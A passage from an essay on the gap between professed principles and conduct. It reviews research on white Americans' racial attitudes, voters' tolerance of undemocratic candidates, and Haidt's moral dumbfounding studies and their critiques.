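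False beliefs also help keep the levels separate. Suppose someone believes in equal opportunity but wants to keep Black children out of the best schools. He can hold on to both if he believes the children would not benefit. Merton mentions a rationalisation of this kind, that giving opportunities to people of inferior mind would waste national resources. Myrdal found whole systems of false beliefs about Black Americans, and thought people distorted the facts in whichever direction best helped them justify themselves. He also became convinced that self-interest seldom entered white people's conscious thoughts about race, because it conflicted so flagrantly with the Creed. But he added that most of them took good care of their interests all the same.

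These distortions are some of Myrdal's best evidence that the principle mattered to white people. Someone who cared nothing for equality could underpay Black workers without having to think them lazy. White people may have wanted the excuse only to answer critics, but Myrdal held that they were defending themselves primarily to themselves. Still, excuses alone do nothing for the workers, so to show that the Creed was operative in any useful sense, Myrdal had to argue that it also changed what people did.

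### Why Myrdal expected the general principle to win

Myrdal's argument relies on public criticism. When a critic points out that someone's valuations conflict, he expected that person to feel a need to reconcile them by changing one or the other. The general valuation is harder to give up because almost everyone shares it and regards it as morally higher. A group that openly rejects it comes into conflict with the rest of society, and if the group is powerful enough, the conflict may end in civil war. Giving up the specific valuation brings the group closer to everyone else.

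Myrdal expected this to happen slowly. In the short run, people who face criticism invent strained arguments or deny any conflict. He noticed that well-off people resist most strongly when someone tries to teach them how the poor live and why. But he thought education, travel and wider discussion would make such evasions harder over the decades, as long as people did not become cynical about morality altogether.

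He believed the effect was already visible. He wrote that without the Creed, it would be impossible to understand why Black Americans did not fare even worse in some regions. This is weak evidence, since he could not compare the real America with a similar one that lacked the Creed. Employers' need for labour and Black Americans' own resistance might also explain why conditions were not worse.

### Ellison's criticism

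The novelist Ralph Ellison (1964), in *An American Dilemma: A Review*, praised Myrdal for showing how prejudice disguises the moral conflict in white people's minds, and for discrediting much racist pseudo-science. But he thought Myrdal had left out power. Myrdal described the causes of racial inequality as a vicious circle, each affecting the others, and Ellison objected that this let him avoid asking who controls the circle and who profits from it. In his own account, Ellison argued that the North lost interest in Black Americans after the Civil War because Northern business wanted to trade with the South. He concluded that America had two moralities, an ideal one in the Creed and a practical one that served capitalism, and that social scientists had helped to reconcile them.

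Ellison noted that Franklin Roosevelt's administration showed more concern for Black Americans than most governments had, yet kept the army segregated. He thought it silly to question the administration's sincerity over this, because parties are guided less by humane feeling than by what they need to hold power. A principle can therefore serve as cover for an institution even when most of the people in it believe what they say. Myrdal's theory would not account for this, because it concerns conflicts within individuals.

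Ellison also objected to Myrdal's claim that Black Americans' lives and opinions were mainly reactions to pressure from whites. He asked whether a people could live for over three hundred years "simply by reacting". The objection also matters for Myrdal's theory of change, because someone has to confront white Americans with their inconsistency before they feel any need to resolve it, and Black Americans had been doing so long before 1944. If the Creed gained ground, some of the credit belongs to the people who insisted on it rather than to the consciences of those who professed it.

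### Asking people about their own inconsistencies

The sociologist Frank Westie tested Myrdal's theory in 1965 on a sample of Indianapolis residents. Interviewers presented pairs of statements, one general and one specific. In one pair, the general statement was that everyone in America should have an equal opportunity to get ahead, and the specific one was about accepting a Black supervisor at work. People endorsed the general statements much more often than the specific ones. When someone's answers conflicted, the interviewer asked about it. Many people recognised the conflict, and those who revised an answer more often changed the specific one to match the general one than the reverse.

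This is what Myrdal predicted, and it is evidence that the general statements had some influence. If people had cared only about keeping Black supervisors out, they could have withdrawn the principle or added an exception to it. But people can tell an interviewer they would accept a Black supervisor without having to work under one. They may also have changed the specific answer because it was more embarrassing. Westie's result therefore shows that the principle can influence what people say once someone points out the inconsistency, which is much less than Myrdal claimed.

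### The gap between principle and policy

National surveys provide much more data but rarely include people's reasons for their answers. Howard Schuman, Charlotte Steeh, Lawrence Bobo and Maria Krysan collected decades of results in *Racial Attitudes in America* (revised edition, 1997). In 1944, 45% of white Americans said that Black people should have as good a chance as white people to get any kind of job. By 1972, 97% said so. White Americans were much less supportive of government action to bring about equality, as their answers on schools show.

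| White Americans | 1964 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Support integrated schools in principle | 64% | 93% |
| Want the federal government to help bring integration about | 38% | 26% |
| Support the principle but not federal action (at least) | 26% | 67% |

The last row follows by subtraction. If 93% support the principle and only 26% want federal action, at least 67% must support the principle without wanting federal action. The gap grew by 41 percentage points in those 22 years, and 29 of those points came from rising support for the principle. Much of the growth therefore reflects people who gave up defending segregation, which is not a good reason to criticise them. The Journalist's Resource reports that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped its question about separate schools in 1985 because so few people still favoured them.

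The sociologist Mary Jackman examined the gap in 1978 by comparing white Americans with different amounts of schooling. The better educated were more likely to endorse integration in principle but hardly more likely to want the government to promote it. This finding counted against Myrdal's expectation that education would strengthen the influence of general principles. Jackman suspected that schooling mainly taught people which answer to give to an abstract question. Michael Margolis and Khondaker Haque replied in 1981 that her respondents might object to the federal government rather than to integration.

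A law against discrimination is closer to the principle of equal opportunity than a programme to overcome the effects of discrimination. The share of white Americans who favoured a law forbidding homeowners to refuse a buyer because of race rose from about a third in the early 1970s to about two-thirds by the mid-1990s. This rise is hard to explain if white Americans only claimed to believe in the principle, since such a law restricts what white homeowners may do with their own property.

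*A Portrait of African American and White Racial Attitudes* (Krysan and Moberg, 2016) reports that white support for government spending to help Black Americans, and for preferential treatment in jobs, had stayed generally low since the 1980s. More white respondents were also declining to answer some questions, saying they had "no interest" in the issue. Krysan and Moberg warn that people may have learned which opinions are respectable, so some of the increase in support for equality may reflect a change in norms rather than in what people believe. They think even a change in norms would be a real change in the racial climate.

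### What the size of the gap can tell us

*Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans’ Diversity Attitudes* (Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann, 2024) measured the gap for individuals, using a 2014 survey of 2,521 Americans of all races. Each person received scores from 0 to 15 for support for diversity in principle, support for policies to promote it, and closeness to people from other groups. The averages were 12.06 for principle, 5.25 for policy and 5.44 for closeness. Both gaps were substantial among Americans of various races and across the political spectrum, though race and party predicted the gap between principle and policy.

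These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Respondents who strongly agree that preferential treatment for racial minorities violates the principle of equal opportunity get no points on that policy question. A woman who thinks it very important to treat everyone equally might, for that reason, reject every preference or special benefit based on race. She might also support laws against discrimination and give legal compliance as her reason. She could score 15 on principle and only 2 on policy, although her opinions are consistent.

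The measure of closeness has a similar problem. The survey asked how people would feel if their child married a Muslim, an atheist, a recent immigrant or someone of another race. Those who approved got three points for each group, and those who said it would make no difference got one. Someone who said it would make no difference in all five cases would score 5, the median. Many people would say that equality requires this indifference. The study shows that Americans like diversity more than they like certain policies, but a difference of seven points does not measure hypocrisy.

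Morgan (2022) found in the General Social Survey that white support for measures to compensate for racial inequality had increased substantially since 2012, by more than the replacement of older generations could explain, while prejudice had decreased only slightly. *The Polarization of White Racial Attitudes and Support for Racial Equality*, in *The Polls-Trends* series, reports the same shift by party and finds that white Democrats' support for such policies now sometimes rivals that of Black Americans.

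The principle cannot explain this increase by itself, because almost everyone already accepted it. Beliefs about the facts may have changed what people thought it required. Krysan and Moberg note that support for policies to help Black Americans is closely related to the belief that Black Americans still face discrimination. People can see a preference as violating equal opportunity if they think employers now treat everyone alike, or as restoring it if they think employers still discriminate. But people may also choose their beliefs about discrimination to suit the policies they already prefer, as Myrdal would have pointed out.

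### Principled objection or group feeling?

The political scientist Paul Sniderman and his colleagues argue that many white Americans oppose these policies because of other principles they hold, such as limited government and individual effort. A voter can want equal opportunity and also think that the federal government should not run local schools. On this account, most people who support equal opportunity but oppose the policies are sincere and face an ordinary conflict between principles.

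In an experiment published in 1991, Sniderman's team told people about a worker who had lost a job, and asked how much help the government should give while the worker looked for another. They varied the worker's race and other details such as sex, age and work record. Conservatives did not favor the white worker, as they should have done if their talk of self-reliance were cover for hostility to Black people. They were more willing to help a Black worker with a dependable record than a similar white one.

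This result refutes the simple claim that conservatives invoke limited government only when the beneficiary is Black, but it may be less reassuring than it looks. Conservatives may have rewarded the dependable Black worker because he defied a stereotype, in which case the stereotype still affected their judgment. People can also be generous to one sympathetic person and hostile to a programme for that person's group.

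David Sears and other psychologists explain the opposition differently. In their theory of "symbolic racism", hostility to Black people has merged with traditional values such as hard work, so saying that Black people should try harder expresses both. Jim Sidanius and his colleagues argue that members of a dominant group want to keep their position and find principles that justify it. In 1996 they found that conservative principles and racial prejudice were more closely related among educated people, who, they pointed out, should be best able to keep the two separate. However, educated people's political opinions tend to be more consistent in general, which would also strengthen this relation.

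Much of the trouble comes from measurement, because people who dislike Black people and people who think everyone should try harder may both agree with a statement such as "Black people should try harder". Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy tried to separate these two groups in a 2005 experiment with white residents of New York State. They described a college scholarship programme and varied the race of the students it would help. Liberals who scored high on racial resentment opposed the programme when it helped Black students but not when it helped white ones. Conservatives who scored high tended to oppose it whatever the students' race.

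Each side's account therefore fits some of the respondents. The resentful liberals' support for scholarships depended on who received them, as Sears and Sidanius would expect. The conservatives applied their objection consistently, as Sniderman would expect, though they may have acquired it because they associated social programmes with Black people.

An experiment by Efrén Pérez and colleagues, which Rajasekar and colleagues describe, suggests that group feeling can also influence people who usually favour equality. When the researchers made white Democrats feel that their racial group was under threat, the Democrats took more conservative positions on immigration and on "legacy" admissions, which favour the children of a college's former students. Their positions on science funding and public infrastructure did not become more conservative, as they would have if the Democrats had lost faith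 in government generally.

### Equality with those above

People may also support equal treatment only when they would benefit from it. Sarat's *Studying American Legal Culture*, a 1977 review of surveys about the law, found that unequal treatment was Americans' most important complaint about their legal system. For example, most people in a survey in Washington, D.C., thought that the police deserved more respect than they got, but an even larger majority thought that wealthy people received preferential treatment. Sarat concluded that people seemed to be demanding equality with those whom the system favours, but not for those below them.

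If he was right, the demand for equality does move people to act, but it is narrower than the words suggest. The stranger who applies to Inge's firm wants to compete with her nephew on equal terms. He may say that everyone deserves a fair chance, and mean it, without having thought about the applicant who could not afford the train fare to the interview. When someone proposes to pay that applicant's fare, the stranger may even feel that he is losing an advantage he had earned.

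Sarat's conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the complaints show. People naturally notice the privileges they lack, and a complaint about the rich does not show indifference to the poor. A better test would be to ask the same people about both kinds of unequal treatment, for instance whether they object as strongly when the police treat a homeless man worse than them as when the police treat a banker better.

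### Which readings fit?

The surveys do not support the general claim that white Americans profess a belief in equal opportunity only as cover. For many people the principle works as a rule against open discrimination, since they came to support a law that enforces it against homeowners like themselves. Many also seem to mean something narrower by equal opportunity than supporters of racial preferences do. The woman who rejects every preference based on race is being consistent with her principle, even if one thinks it a poor principle for a country with America's history.

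Rationalisation fits another group, which includes the resentful liberals in Feldman and Huddy's experiment if they justified their opposition with a principle they did not apply to white students. Jackman's educated respondents may be idle believers of Mill's kind, who learned at school that integration is right but never connected this with any policy. It is harder to tell whether people endorse the principle for show, because someone who wants to impress an interviewer can endorse equality in principle and then oppose a policy on respectable grounds. None of these studies reliably estimates how many people belong to each group.

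One could learn more by asking opponents of racial preferences about preferences that benefit people like themselves. A person who rejects affirmative action because colleges should admit students on merit should also object to legacy admissions, and an employer who gives the same reason should not favour relatives when hiring. Inge might sincerely oppose a law favouring minority applicants because she thinks the best candidate should get the job, but that would be harder to believe if she had just given her nephew a job.

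## Democracy: support in the abstract and choices at the ballot

Democracy is about as popular a principle as equal opportunity, and voters can regularly act on it by rejecting politicians who break democratic rules. Researchers can therefore compare what people say about democracy with how they vote.

### Five principles and ten applications

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked about five general statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that majority vote should decide who holds public office, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions, and that the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Between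 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with each statement.

The interviewers also presented ten statements that apply the principles to particular cases.

| Statement (shortened) | Democratic answer | Where most voters gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote on projects that taxes pay for | Disagree | Both towns |
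| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Disagree | Both towns |
| The American Medical Association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both towns |
| Someone may give a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
| Someone may give a speech for government ownership of big industries | Agree | Neither |
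| An admitted Communist may give a speech for Communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both towns |

Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten in either town. Even among the most educated voters, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects. Prothro and Grigg thought this plainly contradicted the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, since people who pay no tax are citizens too.

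The logic is valid, but few people who endorse a general statement mean it to have no exceptions. Prothro and Grigg acknowledged that many places restricted such votes to taxpayers. The statement about doctors is a weaker test, because someone who dislikes organised voting blocs may be defending equal influence. As for Communists, Ross had argued that democratic principles do not settle whether a democracy should tolerate its enemies. Prothro and Grigg themselves inferred that people who would not let a Communist speak were expressing hostility to Communism, not to free speech. Femia (1979) later questioned whether the survey was sound at all in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*.

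Education made more difference to the answers than town or income did. The highly educated were the most likely to reject limiting a referendum to well-informed voters, although such a rule was the least likely to exclude them. Prothro and Grigg concluded that they better understood what the general principles imply. Jackman, by contrast, found that schooling hardly affected views on integration policy.

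Some people also behaved more democratically than they talked, as LaPiere's hotel owners had. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop him. Prothro and Grigg thought that many people with undemocratic opinions were too apathetic to act on them.

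The political scientist Herbert McClosky compared politicians with the public in a 1964 article, *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*. He surveyed about 3,000 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions and about 1,500 ordinary adults. Nearly nine in ten in each group said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views. But half of the public thought a book with wrong political views did not deserve to be published, compared with fewer than a fifth of the politicians. McClosky concluded that people active in politics were the main guardians of democratic ideals. They argue about such questions more often, so they may see more clearly what free speech requires, but they also have more practice in giving respectable answers.

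### Making voters choose

People could answer these surveys without giving anything up. In *Democracy in America*, Graham and Svolik (2020) made voters choose between democracy and other things they wanted. They also varied which party broke the rules, and so which side benefited.

In August and September 2018, the researchers recruited 1,691 Americans, who first rated 16 policies on taxes, school funding, immigration and marijuana, and judged whether certain political practices were democratic. The vast majority recognised the undemocratic ones. One to three weeks later, each person made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' age, sex, race, profession, experience, party and positions on one economic and one social policy.

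Each description also included a line about something the candidate had said or done. In some contests, this line was neutral for both candidates, saying for example that they had served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In others, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as supporting the closure of polling stations in areas that favour the other party, or saying that a governor from his own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The researchers avoided terms like "voter suppression", so people had to notice the problem themselves.

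An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote from 50.0% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. Graham and Svolik conclude that Americans value democracy, "but not much". Yet a loss of that size would turn a tie into a defeat by 23 points. The loss ranged from about 10 points for wanting to ban a protest to 16 for wanting to prosecute journalists. Voters punished extramarital affairs and a conviction for underpaying taxes more severely than any undemocratic position.

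The loss was smaller among voters with stronger policy preferences. The undemocratic candidate lost 12.9 points among voters who liked the two candidates' policies about equally, but only 3.0 points, which was within the margin of error, among those with the strongest policy preference.

Party loyalty had a similar effect. When a Democrat ran against a Republican and both had neutral records, 63.1% of people chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate had taken an undemocratic position, 54.8% still chose him, a loss of about 13% of his supporters. When the other party's candidate had taken such a position, his support fell from 37.0% to 24.4%, a loss of about a third. A majority of strong partisans stayed with their own party's candidate whatever position he took.

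Random assignment also produced some unlikely candidates, such as Republicans with left-wing policies. Graham and Svolik therefore recalculated the loss for increasingly realistic contests.

| Contests included | Points lost by the undemocratic candidate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 11.7 (10.0 to 13.5) |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 (8.1 to 12.7) |
| As above, and the candidates' policies differ | 7.3 (4.3 to 10.4) |
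| As above, and the Republican is further right on both policies | 3.5 (−2.6 to 9.5) |

They take the last figure as the most realistic. A candidate who loses 3.5 points to an opponent would be defeated only if he would otherwise have won by less than about 7 points, and in 2016 only 5.1% of US House districts were that close. But the interval around the 3.5-point estimate is wide, so the true loss could be zero or nearly as large as in the experiment as a whole. The trend down the table is better evidence than the last row by itself.

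### An assault on the eve of an election

Graham and Svolik also found a real election in which only some voters knew about a candidate's offence when they voted. In May 2017, the night before Montana's special election for the US House, the Republican Greg Gianforte assaulted Ben Jacobs, a *Guardian* reporter who had repeatedly questioned him about health care. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. By then, election officials had received more than 90% of the absentee ballots.

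In 87 precincts where officials had counted absentee and election-day ballots separately, Graham and Svolik measured how much each group's Republican vote had changed since November 2016. They used the change among absentee voters to estimate how the vote would have moved without the assault. The Republican vote fell 3.6 points more among election-day voters, which is their estimate of the assault's effect. Gianforte still won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

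The effect varied widely between precincts. Graham and Svolik estimate that the assault lowered Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by about 8 points in a precinct where Republicans had won half the vote in 2016, by about 2 points where they had won 70%, and not at all where they had won about three-quarters.

These were real votes, and they fit the experiment's finding about partisanship. However, assault is a crime, and voters may have objected to Gianforte's violence without thinking about press freedom. The results are also reported by precinct, so they cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

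### Not seeing the violation

Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many voters who put up with an undemocratic act do not recognise it as undemocratic when they agree with the politician. In late 2020, he showed about 3,300 Americans short accounts of what a senator had done or proposed. In one, the senator proposed to reduce immigration. Another version added a ban on pro-immigration activists protesting in public spaces. In two matching versions, the senator welcomed more immigrants, with or without a ban on protests by anti-immigration activists. People then rated how the senator's behaviour affected democracy.

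| Share who saw the act as highly undemocratic | Left-wing respondents | Right-wing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary act by the other side | 46% | 48% |
| Undemocratic act by the other side | 62% | 51% |
| Undemocratic act by their own side | 36% | 27% |

People on both sides condemned their opponents' ordinary politics more often than their own side's violations of democratic rules. Right-wing respondents judged a left-wing senator much the same whether or not the senator had broken those rules. Krishnarajan estimates that about two-thirds of all respondents saw an undemocratic act they agreed with as at least as democratic as an ordinary act they disagreed with.

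Krishnarajan also asked people to explain their ratings. Those who rationalised wrote more about immigration, taxes and what was good for the country, while the others wrote more about voting, protest and freedom. The two sides might simply define democracy differently, so he had people choose its most important feature beforehand, such as free and fair elections. The bias remained when he then asked how the senator's behaviour affected that feature.

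Rationalising is different from knowingly trading democracy away. Suppose Inge wants less immigration and supports the senator who would ban the protests. If she is making a trade, she thinks the ban is undemocratic but cares more about immigration, and she would prefer a senator with the same immigration policy and no ban. If she is rationalising, she sees no conflict because she does not recognise that her principle covers the ban. Explaining to her that the ban is undemocratic might then change her mind, whereas it would be pointless if she were making a trade, since she would already know.

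People may also know that an act is undemocratic and deny it out of loyalty. Krishnarajan tried to reduce this by first asking whether they approved of the senator, which let them express their feelings before they rated the effect on democracy. That probably helped, but a supporter can answer both questions out of loyalty. He says he cannot tell whether people rationalise consciously.

In February 2021 he repeated the main parts of the study in 22 democracies, with more than 28,000 respondents. The bias appeared in most of them, though the results were inconsistent in Israel and weaker or different on the political right in Taiwan, Tunisia and India. In most countries, more than half of the people who read about an undemocratic act they agreed with did not call it undemocratic. The share was especially high in countries where democracy had recently declined, such as Hungary and Mexico, but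 also high in France and the United States.

### Different ideas of democracy

A person can also support both a strongman and democracy without seeing a contradiction if they think democracy includes obeying a strong ruler. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, studied this possibility using World Values Survey interviews with roughly 75,000 people in 60 countries between 2010 and 2014. Interviewers asked how essential various things were to democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the share who answered 8 or higher.

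| Proposed feature of democracy | Share who rated it 8 or higher |
|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 67% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% |
| The army takes over when government is incompetent | 21% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 18% |

More than a fifth of people accepted both the liberal and the authoritarian features, scoring above 0.6 for each on a scale from 0 to 1. In Japan, people who favoured one set tended to reject the other, but in India they tended to favour the other too. People with authoritarian ideas of democracy were more likely to overrate how democratic their own country was. This would help explain why support for democracy can exceed 80% in undemocratic countries.

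Some of the overlap may come from the survey questions. People who give high marks to everything seem to hold contradictory views, and "people obey their rulers" could just mean that citizens follow the laws an elected government passes. Welzel and Kirsch claimed in a working paper that in most places people misunderstand democracy "in authoritarian ways". The published article, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), more cautiously describes their understanding as ambiguous, with authoritarian ideas mixed into liberal ones and sometimes overshadowing them.

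*The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, 2025) uses a candidate-choice experiment in Poland, where democratic institutions had been weakening for years, to examine whether such differences affect votes. According to a summary by Poliscidata, people who cared less about liberal norms were less likely to punish candidates who violated them. Ideas about democracy therefore seem to matter for conduct, or at least for hypothetical votes. But because the experiment randomly assigned candidates' positions and not voters' ideas, it does not rule out that supporters of a party that breaks the rules adopted an idea of democracy that excuses it.

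### Which results have held up?

The finding that voters punish undemocratic candidates in survey experiments has held up well. Scoggins (2022) pooled such experiments in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline* and found the effect reliable, but he warns that the average obscures an important subset of contests, much as Graham and Svolik's overall figure hides what happens when party and policy line up. Kristian Frederiksen analysed five experiments with 13,922 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United States, and found that younger voters punished such candidates less than older ones (reported in PsyPost, *Younger voters less likely to punish politicians for undemocratic actions, study finds*).

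People might not vote the same way in real elections, judging by research on corruption. The political scientist Trevor Incerti pooled experiments and found that corrupt politicians lost about 32 percentage points in surveys but none, on average, in field experiments that told real voters about the corruption. He suggests that people want to give the respectable answer in a survey, where rejecting a candidate has no consequences for them. But he adds that the field experiments may have underestimated the effect, because the information was weak or did not reach everyone.

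The wish to look respectable should distort candidate-choice experiments less, since each candidate has many features and people can give several reasons for a choice. The experiments may still exaggerate the penalty, because everyone reads about the violation just before choosing. In a real campaign, a voter may never hear of it, or may hear about it from a party that excuses it. Some voters in Montana did turn against a real candidate, which is reassuring, but that was a single election and an unusually dramatic offence.

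### Outweighed or empty?

A voter who chooses an undemocratic candidate may still believe in democracy. Graham and Svolik chose fairly modest violations of democratic principles, not steps to outright dictatorship. A voter who thinks the other party will take away her mother's health insurance can reasonably put up with an unfair map of electoral districts. If voters' support for democracy were empty, it would have had no weight in Graham and Svolik's statistical model of their choices, but it had 18%, compared with 22% for party, 27% for economic policy and 33% for social policy.

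The people who deserted their own party are the best evidence that the principle moves people to act, because they gave up something they wanted. Some may have had another motive, such as a dislike of political fights. But because the candidates were varied at random, it is hard to argue that these people would have left their party anyway.

The double standard is harder to explain as voters simply weighing democracy against party and policy, because a violation should then count equally against either party's candidate. Even after adjusting for people's preference for their own party, the model's estimates show them punishing its violations only about half as heavily as the other party's. They were also more lenient towards their own side when both candidates came from the same party, which would win however they voted.

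Partisans may not see their own side's violations as violations, as Krishnarajan's results suggest. Or they may see them and welcome the benefit, since an unfair map gives their party extra seats. Graham and Svolik asked people what counted as undemocratic, but did so weeks before the vote. Krishnarajan asked how people saw an act, but not whether they would vote for the politician behind it. Asking people both questions about the same candidate, as they choose how to vote, would show how many loyal voters recognize the violations they excuse.

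## Are principles chosen after the verdict?

Many of Krishnarajan's respondents seem to have decided first whether they agreed with a senator, and only then whether the senator had behaved democratically. If people usually judge in this order, the principles they cite are weak evidence of why they reached their verdicts. Inge, for example, would feel at once that her nephew should get the job and then look for a principle that favours him.

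### Intuition first, reasons later

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that intuition normally causes the verdict in most moral judgments, and that people start reasoning afterwards, when somebody asks them to justify it. He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes several steps. He says that people justifying a verdict argue like a lawyer defending a client, although they feel like a judge looking for the truth.

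Haidt does leave reasoning some influence. One person's arguments can change another's verdict, though he thinks they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener, which is close to what Ross called persuasion. Someone who imagines being in another person's place may also have a second intuition that competes with the first. And people occasionally reason their way to a verdict against their intuition, mostly when the intuition is weak. If it is strong, they tend to hold both verdicts, saying one while still feeling the other. Inge might conclude after long thought that the stranger deserves the job, say so at a meeting, and still feel that it belongs to her nephew.

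Much of Haidt's evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment, so he offered his model only as a plausible alternative. He also showed that some of the evidence for the opposite view was weak. Other researchers had found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and had concluded that the belief explains the verdict. Haidt replied that people may equally well adopt the belief because they already oppose abortion.

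His own evidence has a similar weakness. He and two colleagues had asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. But an act may bother people because they think it is wrong, so this correlation doesn't show that the feeling came first.

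### Running out of reasons

Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the story excludes both, and many eventually say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding".

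For years, the only evidence was one small study, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. An interviewer spoke to about 30 students at the University of Virginia and challenged every reason they gave. At first 20% thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32% did, so about two-thirds still disapproved. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also judged a story about cannibalism and one about a man who must steal a drug to save his wife. They were offered juice in which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and the chance to sign away their souls. The researchers expected the students to reason in the ordinary way only about the stolen drug.

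In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people had reasons all along but the interviewer had ruled them out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

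The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had done. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the siblings' act to have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of those they asked said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

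In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove of the siblings' act, because they believed that it was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Only four of 53 students met both conditions and still said that the act was "not OK", and after follow-up interviews only one of the four still counted as dumbfounded. Of the other three, one withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle that only harm matters, and the third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which is Hare's "inverted commas" use of a moral word.

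### Endorsing a reason and using it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people can endorse a reason without having used it. In their example, John suggests a swim to his friend Pat, who says it is too much effort. John then remembers that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat sincerely agrees that the crowd is a reason to stay away, but it had nothing to do with his decision.

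McHugh and colleagues therefore attributed a verdict to a principle only if people had also mentioned that principle when they first explained the verdict in their own words. If the principle was that harmful activities are wrong, people also had to apply it elsewhere, for example to boxing and rugby. The table shows how these conditions affected the results in their largest study, of 502 people online.

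| People left out of the count | People remaining | "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on breaking norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who both endorsed such a reason and had mentioned it | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but harm counts only if they also condemned risky sports | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Even by Royzman's criteria, which the second row applies, about one person in nine was dumbfounded. His estimate of nearly zero was probably low partly because his sample was small and his interviews encouraged people to become consistent. But dumbfounding is a minority response by any of these measures, and more people offered a reason than admitted to having none. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) had found similar rates: 17% of people in interviews admitted that they had no reason, as did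 between 16% and 20% in comparable computer tasks.

The condition about sports is too strict. Someone can blame the siblings for risking their family's happiness and still think boxers may risk their own health, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Their best evidence is that, of the 125 people who concluded that the siblings had done nothing wrong, 66 had endorsed one of the reasons Royzman treated as grounds for condemning them, yet endorsing it made no visible difference to their verdict.

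In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. They suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, much as they learn other categories, and that nobody gives reasons when an act is too taboo to discuss. In January 2016, for instance, a committee of the Scottish parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, and its chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent". The incest taboo shows that an uncontested rule can keep its full force after people have forgotten the reasons for it, although Mill thought that people stop applying a doctrine to their own conduct once nobody contests it.

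In a further experiment, reported in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) gave participants a second task to occupy their minds. Participants then offered reasons less often, but their verdicts stayed much the same. This supports Haidt's claim that people can judge without working out reasons, at least when the act is a familiar taboo.

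Equal opportunity is different because people have argued about it for generations. Inge is unlikely to be dumbfounded about her nephew, since she can cite merit, family duty, his hard childhood or an owner's right to choose. She can pick whichever suits the verdict she already prefers.

### The victim's name

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people pick principles in this way. They used dilemmas in which killing one person would save many. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would accept the killing, while someone who thinks it always wrong to kill the innocent would reject it. Under either principle, the victim's race should not matter, and 87% of 238 students surveyed beforehand agreed that it should not.

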